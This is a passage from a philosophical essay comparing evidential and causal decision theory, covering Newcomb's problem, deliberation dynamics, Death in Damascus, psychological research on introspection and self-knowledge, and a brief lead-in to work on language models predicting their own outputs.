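Taking both boxes is therefore better only when the gap between the two credences is below 0.001, the threshold Lewis calculated. In Khan's general version, the threshold is the sure gain divided by the amount that depends on the prediction. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be 0.1.

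If p₁ stays at 0.99 and p₂ at 0.01, the law of motion leads the agent to take one box. But on Eells's view, she learns about her own beliefs and desires as she deliberates, so her act should become weaker evidence about the million. Skyrms represents this by making the gap between p₁ and p₂ widest when she is undecided and shrinking it smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

As an invented example, let q be the probability that she will take both boxes, and let the gap be 3.92 × q × (1 − q), which is 0.98 when q is 0.5. If she starts undecided, taking one box looks far better, so q falls. The gap narrows as q falls, reaching 0.001 when q is about 0.00026. The two acts are then equally good, and her deliberation stops. This equilibrium is stable because if q fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and q would rise again. She would end up certain of taking both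 boxes only if she started out more than about 99.97% sure that she would take them.

Skyrms, quoted by Huttegger, describes the stalled agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The agent is almost sure that she will take one box. At this equilibrium, EDT arguably permits either act, while CDT permits only taking both boxes, so knowing her own leanings has not made the two theories agree.

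Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which makes the agent avoid indecision late in her deliberation. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT, where an agent's wants count only through her preferences. It is also unclear why urgency should lead her to take two boxes instead of one. In the example above, an agent in a hurry would surely take one box, since she is already more than 99.9% confident that she will.

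### Letting the correlation fade

Huttegger keeps the law of motion but changes how the agent learns about herself. Skyrms's model assumes that her act stops being evidence about the million only when she is certain what she will do. Huttegger points out that she could finish learning about her inclinations while still undecided. In Skyrms's equilibrium, she stops deliberating while her act is still evidence about the million. But a rational person seems to have no reason to stop thinking just because two acts are momentarily tied, when further thought might reveal something relevant.

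In Huttegger's model, p₁ and p₂ therefore change separately from her choice probability. While p₁ is higher than p₂, learning about herself lowers p₁ and raises p₂. Once they are equal, they stay equal. Huttegger calls this the *independence dynamics*. Suppose, for example, that each round of learning halves the gap:

| Rounds of learning | p₁ | p₂ | Advantage of one box under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
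| 0 | 0.9900 | 0.0100 | $979,000 |
| 5 | 0.5153 | 0.4847 | $29,625 |
| 9 | 0.5010 | 0.4990 | $914 |
| 10 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | −$43 |
| In the limit | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | −$1,000 |

She leans more and more towards one box as long as it has the advantage. After the tenth round the gap is below 0.001, and her leaning reverses. The gap never widens again, so taking both boxes keeps the advantage and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both.

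The agent's final credence of 0.5 that the opaque box contains the million comes from requiring p₁ and p₂ to add up to 1. Huttegger also lets them vary independently, and describes one version in which the agent ends up certain that the box is empty whichever choice she makes. As Khan notes, the value at which the credences meet affects only how much she expects to win, since taking both boxes is better whatever that value is.

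Huttegger also argues that Skyrms's equilibrium is fragile. Even if learning stopped whenever the two acts were tied, any slight further narrowing of the gap would make taking two boxes look better and restart the deliberation.

But the return to two boxes could take a very long time. Suppose that in each round the logarithm of the odds on taking both boxes changes in proportion to the difference in value between the acts. If the gap halves after each round, the advantages that the million gives to one box add up to $1,960,000 in total. The extra thousand dollars favors two boxes by only $1,000 each round, so the agent needs 1,960 rounds to get back to her original leaning. If she had to choose before then, she would still be leaning towards one box. Huttegger's result concerns where deliberation ends, so this does not refute it, but it does make the result less useful to anyone with limited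 time.

A theorem in Skyrms's paper on ratifiability also limits which agents the model can apply to. Suppose a "nice demon" predicts whether an agent will choose option 1 or option 2. If the prediction is correct, the agent receives 1 unit for option 1 or 2 units for option 2. If it is wrong, she receives nothing. She is certain that the demon is right and 90% confident that she will choose option 1. EDT values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 2 throughout her deliberation. But if she becomes certain that she will choose option 1, CDT values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0, because the demon has already predicted option 1.

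For the theories to agree, she would have to come to give some credence to the demon's being wrong. A bookmaker could exploit that change by getting a bet on the demon's being wrong from her for nothing, while she thinks it is worthless, and selling it back to her once she thinks it has some value. The same argument applies to Huttegger's agent if she begins certain that the predictor is right, so his model needs her to have some doubt from the start. Skyrms allows that defenders of the evidential approach might exclude such extreme starting credences.

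### Agents moved only by their reasons

Huttegger limits his main result, that deliberation removes the correlation, to an agent who *acts with integrity*, meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts as correct. If she believes this about herself, and she learns everything about those credences and utilities by deliberating, her act gives her no further evidence about the million.

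She may instead suspect that something else influences her, perhaps a habit that the predictor has noticed and she has not. Then p₁ may stay above p₂ however well she knows her reasons. EDT recommends taking both boxes once the gap between p₁ and p₂ falls below 0.001, even if some correlation remains. But if the gap stops shrinking at 0.01, the expected payoff of taking one box stays $9,000 higher, and EDT recommends taking one.

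Huttegger regards this agent as being of two minds, one that weighs reasons and another that influences her choice in ways she can only observe from outside. A follower of CDT can be in the same position. She will still take both boxes, but she won't believe that her beliefs and desires alone determine her choice, so Huttegger says she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

Huttegger's restriction is narrower than Ramsey's thesis that a person's present choice is never evidence to her about the past, but it still excludes some reasonable people. Huttegger accepts that believing one's choices have hidden causes is not obviously irrational, and someone who hears that a predictor has been right about thousands of strangers might well come to believe it.

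Lewis objects that decision theory should also serve people with imperfect self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that every decision theory requires things that some people cannot do. CDT, for example, requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. He also borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's argument that it is unclear how people could act on their beliefs without introspective access to them. This access need not be conscious. If a belief can be unconscious, so can a belief about that belief, and an agent may know what she believes without being able to put it into words.

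Stalnaker answers the objection that people cannot describe many of their beliefs, but his argument does not show that their beliefs about their own minds are accurate. If a woman mistakes her strong leaning towards one box for a weak leaning, the loop will start from the wrong probability for her choice, and she may draw the wrong conclusion about the million.

### Death in Damascus

A follower of CDT can ignore the loop in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. The loop matters when the better act depends on the state. In a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death's appointment book is based on highly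 accurate predictions made weeks in advance, and a person dies only if the book lists the city where he will be.

Khan gives the problem to Tereza, who values survival at 10 and would lose 1 by travelling:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let d be her credence that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, the acts have these values:

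Stay: 10 × (1 − d)

Flee: 9d − (1 − d) = 10d − 1

They are equal when 20d = 11, or d = 0.55. She should flee if her credence is higher and stay if it is lower.

But d depends on what she expects to do. Suppose Death predicts each choice correctly 99% of the time, and let f be her probability of fleeing. Then:

d = 0.99 × (1 − f) + 0.01 × f = 0.99 − 0.98f

| Probability of fleeing | Credence that Death is in Damascus | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
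|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.794 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 0.449 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.206 | 7.94 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Whichever act she leans towards, the other soon looks better. Neither act is ratifiable, because if she were certain of either one, she would prefer the other. The two are equally good only when 0.99 − 0.98f = 0.55, so f = 0.44 / 0.98 ≈ 0.449.

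Khan gives this figure as 0.474, including in the revised version posted in January 2024. That does not fit the payoffs above. It would be correct if fleeing lowered the payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, because the acts would then be equal at a credence of 0.525 that Death is in Damascus. Elsewhere, Khan correctly calculates that Tereza is indifferent when her credence that Death is in *Aleppo* is 0.45, which implies a figure of 0.449. The discrepancy does not affect Khan's main argument.

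Whether Tereza reaches the equilibrium depends on how she changes her mind. If at every step she became certain that she would do whichever act then looked better, she would switch between staying and fleeing forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that if she adjusts her credences continuously, she will settle at the equilibrium without switching back and forth. If she adjusts them in separate steps, she may overshoot the equilibrium, but she will still settle there if the steps shrink suitably.

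EDT seems to avoid the instability. If she stays, Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.01, so staying is worth 0.1. If she flees, he is in Damascus with probability 0.01, so fleeing is worth −0.9. She will probably die either way, so she may as well spare herself the journey.

### Why the path of self-knowledge matters

Khan asks what happens if an evidential deliberator in Tereza's position gradually learns about herself, as in Huttegger's model. Let a₁ be her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and a₂ her credence that he is in Aleppo given that she flees. Under EDT, the acts are worth:

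Stay: 10 × a₁

Flee: 9 × (1 − a₂) − a₂ = 9 − 10 × a₂

Staying and fleeing are equally good when a₁ + a₂ = 0.9. Staying is better if the sum is higher, and fleeing is better if it is lower. In Newcomb's problem, the comparison between the options depended on the *difference* between two credences, which shrank as the agent learned about herself. In Tereza's problem, it depends on their *sum*, which can rise, fall or stay the same as the credences get closer to each other.

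She starts with a₁ at 0.01 and a₂ at 0.99. These are three ways in which they could become equal:

| How the credences meet | Final credence that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move by the same amount | 0.50 | 5 | 4 |
| Only a₂ changes | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Only a₁ changes | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

In all three cases her act ends up giving her no evidence about Death, yet she should flee in the second and stay in the other two. Khan considers the first path the most plausible, because both starting credences reflect Death's reliability and there is no good reason to revise only one of them. On that path the sum of the two credences never changes, so their starting values determine what she does. Since those add up to 1, she stays.

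Khan proves that the same contrast holds for a wide class of problems with two acts and two states. In problems structured like Newcomb's, any process that stops the act from being evidence leads to the same choice. In problems like Tereza's, the choice depends on how the two credences come together and, on some paths, on how quickly they do so relative to the change in her leaning. Tereza would end at the causal deliberator's equilibrium only if the process reached exactly the right point, and Khan thinks that agreement between the theories would then look forced.

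Her standard for agreement is rather strict. Joyce holds that at the equilibrium Tereza may choose either act, so his version of CDT permits an evidential deliberator to stay. Khan anticipates this and replies that the only ratifiable act is the mixed one, in which Tereza uses a chance device to flee with the equilibrium probability. But even if the two theories can permit the same act, the evidential deliberator on the first path thinks that staying is better by 1, while the causal deliberator values the two acts equally.

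The first path also ends oddly. Tereza is certain that she will stay, but she still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, although she began by believing that he predicts her correctly 99% of the time. Once she knows her reasons for staying, her act may give her no further evidence about Death, but those reasons should still be evidence about him.

Suppose that a₁ and a₂ become equal but continue to follow Tereza's leaning, so that both are 0.01 + 0.98f. Fleeing is then better when f is below 0.449, and staying is better when f is above it. She settles at 0.449, as the causal deliberator does, and the speeds don't have to match precisely. Huttegger makes a similar assumption in one version of his Newcomb model, where an agent who is certain of taking both boxes comes to believe that the million is not there. Khan has shown that a fading correlation is not enough to make the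 two theories agree, but a fuller account of what Tereza learns about herself might still do so.

### Where deliberation should stop

Followers of CDT disagree about whether Tereza has to reach the equilibrium before she chooses, and what she may do once she reaches it. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain Joyce's position with a version in which Death is never wrong, life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. An agent who is 90% sure that she will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. Learning these values gives her new information. If she regards herself as rational, she should now think that she is more likely to flee, and so that Death is more likely to be in Aleppo. Joyce holds that she must use all such free information before she acts. She has no more of it to use only when her probability of fleeing is 0.4995 and the two acts are equally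 good, and she may then pick either.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. If Tereza settled firmly on staying or fleeing, she could foresee wishing she had chosen differently. According to Armendt, Arntzenius therefore requires an ideally rational person to be in equilibrium *whenever* she assesses her options, because she should never have the wrong credences in the first place. The step-by-step story of deliberation only helps us see that an equilibrium exists. Arntzenius recommends the mixed act, which he understands as acting while one's credences in the two options have their equilibrium values.

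Armendt thinks that CDT needs neither requirement. At each moment, it recommends the act that is best according to the agent's current beliefs. If Tereza gets tired or has to leave before she reaches the equilibrium, she can rationally do whatever looks best at that point. Joyce would accept this when further thought would take too much time or effort, so the two disagree here mainly about ideal agents. For problems in which deliberation would end in a tie, Armendt suggests picking one of the options without calculating the equilibrium.

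Armendt uses this account to answer an objection from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. A brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. Mary thinks she is unlikely to shoot, so she infers that she probably does not have the lesion and would probably hit Alfred if she shot. CDT therefore recommends shooting, which Egan thinks is plainly irrational.

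Armendt replies that the intuition against shooting comes from following Mary's deliberation for only one step. If Mary now favours shooting, she probably has the lesion and would miss. Once she believes this, CDT recommends not shooting. But if she then expects not to shoot, she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Egan compares the advice based on her first beliefs with the beliefs she has one step later. Armendt's reply is persuasive if Mary keeps deliberating. If she acts on her first beliefs, as Armendt allows, CDT still recommends shooting, and anyone who shares Egan's intuition will still object.

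Joyce's permission to pick either act is hard to defend if the agent knows her own habits. Soares and Levinstein point out that an agent who often faces such problems should be well calibrated about her own choices. If her equilibrium credence in staying is about 0.5 but she stays 90% of the time, she has ignored evidence about herself. Once she accounts for it, she is no longer in equilibrium, and fleeing looks better.

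Skyrms reaches a related result for a "mean demon" who predicts an agent's choice. She loses 50 units if she chooses option 1 as predicted and 100 units if she chooses option 2 as predicted. Neither option is ratifiable, so she cannot consistently know both that she will maximise expected utility and how she would break a tie. If she knows only that she will maximise expected utility, her credences that the demon predicted options 1 and 2 must be 2/3 and 1/3, which make the expected losses equal. She can therefore remain in equilibrium only if she cannot foresee how she will break the tie.

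Soares and Levinstein assume that she breaks the tie with a mental coin whose bias matches her credences. This keeps her calibrated, but she can still do badly if Death can predict the coin. With Khan's payoffs, Tereza would value her situation at 4.5 at the equilibrium. But if Death predicted each outcome of the mental coin correctly 99% of the time, her average result would be 0.551 × 0.1 − 0.449 × 0.9, or about −0.35, whereas always staying would bring her 0.1. A fair coin that Death could *not* predict would be worth 4.5 wherever he was. Whether randomising helps therefore depends on what Death can predict. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) argues that in many of these cases the proposal to make a mixed decision relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively defends an alternative from Joyce.

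Schwarz describes a case in which reaching the equilibrium would be fatal. Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill anyone who ends up unsure what to do. With Khan's payoffs, a firm decision to stay would be worth 4 on average and a firm decision to flee 3. Neither decision is ratifiable, since Tereza would want to switch as soon as she made it, but either is much better than remaining undecided.

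## A person who misreads her own mind: evidence from psychology and decision rules for such agents

Eells's metatickle argument and the models of agents who learn from their own leanings both require self-knowledge that, as Lewis objected, ordinary people may lack. Psychologists have tested how well people know their reasons for a choice, the strength of their desires and what they are about to do, and have found that people know some of these much better than others.

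### Explaining a choice

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered. In a similar study with four different nightgowns, 378 shoppers also tended to favour the one on the right.

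In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence later answers. For example, they expected students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

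People also say that things influenced them when those things had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect as those students reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause such a response, as an observer would.

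Critics have questioned both the experiments and the conclusion. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their data. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Silins (2021), in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, notes that Nisbett and Wilson do not report what reasons the shoppers gave, although later writers often repeat that they praised the feel of the stockings. Some may have said they picked at random. Nisbett and Wilson also suggest that people looked at the garments from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later ones. If so, a shopper who denied that position itself had influenced her was not entirely wrong.

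*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises another objection, which matters more for decision theory: researchers who use the stocking study against introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Eells's argument does not require the smoker to know where her urge came from. Similarly, a shopper could know exactly how much she liked the right-hand stockings without knowing that their position made her like them. But if the position changed how she decided and not what she liked, her ignorance would be a problem for Eells, for the same reason that a gene that makes smokers impulsive is a problem.

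### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they get something they did not choose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and the participant then explained the choice.

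Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said in a later interview is counted. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Their explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, such as praising a smile while looking at a solemn face.

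Later experiments gave similar detection rates. In a computerised replication in Singapore, described in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. In the supermarket study described in *Choice Blindness* (2006), researchers secretly swapped two kinds of jam or tea after shoppers had tasted both and picked one. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people made the opposite error and confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through a wrong movement.

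But people who say nothing may still have noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerised version with eight swaps per person and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly picked out 84% after the researchers explained the trick. The ten people who had reported no swaps later identified 6.7 of the eight on average. Nine of those ten said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for whichever picture they saw. Pupils also widened at swaps that people did not report.

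Silent detection explains fewer of the unreported swaps when the pictures are faces. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants later identified only about 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, and they missed about a quarter of all the swaps both at the time and later. Grassi and colleagues have shown that politeness or indifference can lead people to give reasons for a choice they did not make, but some of their participants do seem to have been fooled.

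Even a person who is fooled may have known what she wanted when she chose. Davies (2017), in *Self-knowledge, Deliberation, and Memory*, argues that memory is important in explaining what people often regard as failures of introspection. Someone could be fully aware of a slight preference between two strangers' faces and forget it a few seconds later. This forgetting would not be a problem for Eells's agent, who only needs to know her desires until she acts.

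### The strength of desires

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured something closer to what the metatickle argument requires. In three studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices and compared these estimates with the reports.

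For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44 for homes.

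Another 421 people saw a participant's choices and tried to work out the weights. Even with a bonus for accuracy, their average correlations were only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own preferences that an observer cannot infer from their choices.

Participants knew less about their method of deciding. They reported whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as ignoring every attribute except the most important one. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% by chance. Accuracy varied greatly between people, and those who rated themselves as more insightful were no more accurate, so a person cannot easily tell whether she knows herself well.

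These results are better than Lewis might have expected, but they still fall short of what EDT needs in the smoking case, where the smoker's signal of her urge had to be right nearly 98% of the time. For a yes-or-no state that half of all people are in, a signal with a correlation of 0.86 is right 93% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.57 less than 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because attribute weights are not yes-or-no states. The conditions were also favourable, since the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices.

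### Forecasting one's own acts

A person can know her desires and still be wrong about what she will do. Before a charity flower sale, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a daffodil. While 83% predicted that they would, the students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one. In fact, 43% did. The students overestimated everyone, but themselves much more than their peers.

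Suppose these percentages describe a group of 100 students. Even if all 43 buyers had predicted that they would buy a flower, 40 of the 83 students who predicted a purchase would have been wrong. Someone who knew only the overall rate and guessed that nobody would buy one would have been wrong about 43. Asking the students about themselves was therefore hardly more accurate than using the base rate, and may have been less accurate. In further experiments, Epley and Dunning found that people used information about how others had behaved to predict their peers' behavior but neglected it when predicting their own.

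A 2014 article in The Psychologist describes the same pattern for other acts, such as voting and cooperating with a partner in an experiment. These acts are all socially desirable, so people have a motive to overestimate themselves. Their forecasts may be better for less flattering acts. Predicting how many of one's peers will do something is also easier than predicting which of them will.

Still, the bias matters for an agent who learns from her own choice probabilities. If she puts her chance of an act at 83% when people like her perform it 43% of the time, she will also misjudge everything that correlates with the act. She may know that she wants to help the charity but overlook how often people with that wish fail to act on it.

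### Interpreting one's own mind

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, but few now think that such knowledge is infallible. Silins discusses Rogers Albritton's example of a blindfolded student who expects a razor to be drawn across his throat. For a moment he believes he is in pain, but he is feeling only the cold of an icicle. If people can misread even a sensation, then a felt tickle is a less certain guide to a hidden state than it first appears.

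Carruthers argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* that people work out their own beliefs, desires and decisions with the same mental faculty they use to understand other people. That faculty has no direct access to any of these states, so it has to interpret behaviour, circumstances and sensory experience. A person has more evidence in her own case, because she can hear her own inner speech and see her own mental images, but she still has to infer from them what she believes, wants or has decided.

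Carruthers's main example comes from experiments in which students write an essay against their own opinion, such as one in favour of higher tuition fees. Some believe they freely chose to write it, while others believe they had little choice. Both groups write equally good arguments, but only the students who believe they chose freely then report weaker opposition to higher fees. If the researchers first ask how important the issue is, these students say it is unimportant and then report the same opposition as before.

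According to Carruthers, the students feel bad because they interpret themselves as having freely done something bad. They then choose whichever available answer makes the essay seem less bad, and their discomfort fades. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know that they were misreporting it, which should make them feel worse.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a more direct account in *Mindreading* (2003). They propose a monitoring mechanism that takes a belief, such as that fees should not rise, and produces the further belief "I believe that fees should not rise", without having to examine the person's behaviour or inner speech. People still interpret themselves when they explain *why* they did something, so the account allows for made-up reasons. Carruthers objects that nobody has given a principled account of when people use the direct method and when they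 interpret themselves. The students were reporting an ordinary opinion, which is the kind of state a direct method should reach.

A commenter on Carruthers's essay argues that people can't interpret their own minds without some direct access to them. To infer a belief from a sentence in her inner speech, a person needs reason to think that such sentences usually match her beliefs, and it is hard to see how she could have checked this without some other access to those beliefs. Carruthers could answer that a person learns the connection by noticing how other people's words fit what they later do.

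The results of Morris and colleagues do not settle the dispute. The people who made the choices knew their own preferences better than observers did, as a direct account predicts. But the observers had no access to anyone's inner speech, so Carruthers can explain the difference too.

The metatickle argument requires only that people know their desires, however they come to know them. But if Carruthers is right, a person learns what she wants partly by interpreting her own choices. Before she chooses, she should therefore often expect to learn something from her choice about her desires, and through them about any hidden cause.

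### A rule for agents who do not know their own credences

Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, assume that nobody knows her own mind perfectly. They borrow the term *luminous* from the philosopher Timothy Williamson for a condition that a person can know obtains whenever it does. A person's credences are not luminous, because nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Her utilities and options are not luminous either. In one of their examples, John wrongly thinks that picking up $100 from the pavement is one of his options. When he bends down, his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital.

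Isaacs and Levinstein call an agent's actual credences, utilities and available acts her *decision situation*. They propose evaluating acts with her credences conditional on the situation she is really in, whether or not she knows that she is in it. They call such theories *self-confident*, and there is a version of both EDT and CDT. For self-confident EDT, the value of an act is:

Value of A = Σ Cr(result | A, actual decision situation) × utility of the result

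This is a fixed-state prediction in which the state is the agent's own mind.

The main example is Jane, whose credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. She gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. She also treats her credence in rain as no evidence about the weather, so if that credence is actually 0.6, she would still be 60% confident of rain on the supposition that it is 0.4. A bookmaker offers her two tickets at 25 cents each. Ticket 1 pays $1 if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4. Ticket 2 pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6.

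Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6. She then has a credence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 that ticket 1 will pay and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 that ticket 2 will pay. If she follows the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility, she buys ticket 1. But that ticket pays only if her credence is 0.4, so she is bound to lose. The self-confident rule conditions on her actual credence of 0.6. Ticket 1 then has no chance of paying, and ticket 2 pays if it stays dry, which has a probability of 0.4. The calculation for a credence of 0.4 is the mirror image:

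| Her actual credence in rain | Ticket | Expected gain, ordinary rule | Expected gain, self-confident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 (rain, credence 0.4) | 5 cents | −25 cents |
| 0.6 | 2 (dry, credence 0.6) | −5 cents | 15 cents |
| 0.4 | 1 (rain, credence 0.4) | −5 cents | 15 cents |
| 0.4 | 2 (dry, credence 0.6) | 5 cents | −25 cents |

Under the ordinary rule, Jane loses 25 cents regardless of her credence or the weather. Under the self-confident rule, she always buys a ticket that can win. She would approve of having this rule installed if she could, because by her own ordinary credences she would win half the time and gain 25 cents on average.

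Isaacs and Levinstein make the same point with a robot called Hal. Hal's designer cannot make him certain of his own credences, but she can program him to act on credences conditional on his real situation, which gives him the benefits of self-knowledge even though he lacks it.

### Advice that is correct but hard to follow

Jane can't install a rule in herself. If her credence in rain is 0.6, the correct advice is to buy ticket 2, but she doesn't know that her credence is 0.6, and ticket 1 looks better to her. Isaacs and Levinstein quote the philosopher Frank Jackson, who says that a guide to action needs "a story from the inside of an agent". They admit that their rule can seem mad from the inside. Under it, Jane should accept a nickel to bet her life that her decision situation is exactly what it is, although she would probably expect to die.

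They reply that ordinary decision theory has the same defect. Suppose a woman has a high credence in rain but has no idea how high it is, and someone offers her a bet on rain at even odds. The ordinary rule recommends the bet because of a credence she cannot identify, so it doesn't guide her either. Neither rule can guide John, because both select from the acts actually available to him, and he is wrong about which acts those are. If no rule can always guide such people, they may as well have one that recommends winning bets.

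This reply shows that guidance is a matter of degree, but the ordinary rule gives Jane more of it than the self-confident rule does. If she is unsure whether her credence in rain is 0.60 or 0.61, the ordinary rule gives the same advice either way for almost any bet on rain. When she does choose wrongly, her choice is nearly as good, by her own standards, as the right one. The self-confident rule can require her to stake everything on whether her credence is 0.60 or 0.61. A small gap in her self-knowledge therefore makes the ordinary rule slightly hard to follow, but it can make the self-confident rule impossible to follow. The proposal works better as a specification for Hal, or as a standard for others to judge Jane's choice by, than as advice to Jane.

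Sometimes, though, the self-confident rule is easier to follow than ordinary CDT, because a person can reason by cases. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is confident that he is not one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press it. He is unsure whether he prefers a world without psychopaths. Ordinary CDT recommends pressing if he has that preference, so he can't tell what it recommends. Under self-confident CDT, he can reason that if he has the preference, he is probably a psychopath and pressing would kill him, and if he lacks it, he has no reason to press. Either way, he should not press the button.

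### When the hidden state stays hidden

Isaacs and Levinstein apply the same reasoning to smoking. Susan would enjoy any cigarette, and someone offers her a Camel. She does not know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, but she believes one of these preferences goes with a condition that causes cancer. In fact she prefers Camels and associates that preference with the condition, though she isn't sure that she does either. Accepting the Camel would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so under ordinary EDT she should refuse it. Self-confident EDT holds her actual preference fixed. Accepting the cigarette then gives her no further evidence about her preference or the condition, so she should smoke. She can work this out without knowing which brand she prefers.

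The rule does for Susan what the metatickle does for a smoker with full self-knowledge, but it conditions on Susan's beliefs and desires even if she is unsure of them. In the earlier smoking example, if the urge is one of the woman's desires, self-confident EDT holds fixed whether she has it, even though she cannot tell, and recommends smoking either way.

A defender of ordinary EDT need not accept this. Isaacs and Levinstein support their rule with a theorem of I. J. Good, which implies that an agent should expect to choose at least as well with credences conditional on a true answer as with her present ones. But the theorem assumes that her acts are independent of the states she is unsure about, and the smoker's acts are not. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that credences conditional on the truth should still be more accurate, and so no worse for making decisions. A follower of EDT who would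 pay to keep Newcomb's box closed already thinks that more accurate credences can be worse for making decisions.

For ordinary EDT, then, a person's act remains evidence about a relevant state that she cannot identify, provided she *realises* that she can't. Most people in the stocking study were sure that position had not influenced them. A smoker who is just as sure that she has no urge, and is wrong, will put her chance of cancer at 0.125 whatever she does. EDT will recommend smoking, although her forecast should have been 0.725. If she then reads about these experiments and begins to doubt her self-knowledge, her act becomes evidence about the urge again, and EDT may recommend abstaining, even though she has learned nothing about the gene or the effects of smoking.

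Self-confident EDT avoids that reversal only when the hidden state is part of the decision situation. The gene that makes smokers impulsive changes neither what the woman believes nor what she wants, so her act is still evidence about the gene. The rule could also hold fixed her way of deciding, which works if both acts remain possible, as they do for an impulsive smoker. But if her beliefs, desires and way of deciding together determine her act, the other act has probability zero and no evidential value, as in Ahmed's bets on the past.

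## Trained models asked to predict themselves: what has been measured

Researchers can test self-knowledge more directly in a neural network than in a person, because they can record the network's internal states, alter them and ask the same question again. Most of this work is on language models, and it measures three abilities that are easy to confuse: predicting what the model would output, reporting the internal state that produces the output, and using such a report to make a choice.

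Eells's metatickle argument requires the second and third. The smoker has to know her urge and take it into account when she judges her chance of cancer. She does not have to predict whether she will smoke, and a correct prediction would not be enough. She might know from experience that she nearly always smokes after dinner without knowing whether the cause is craving or habit.

### Predicting an output

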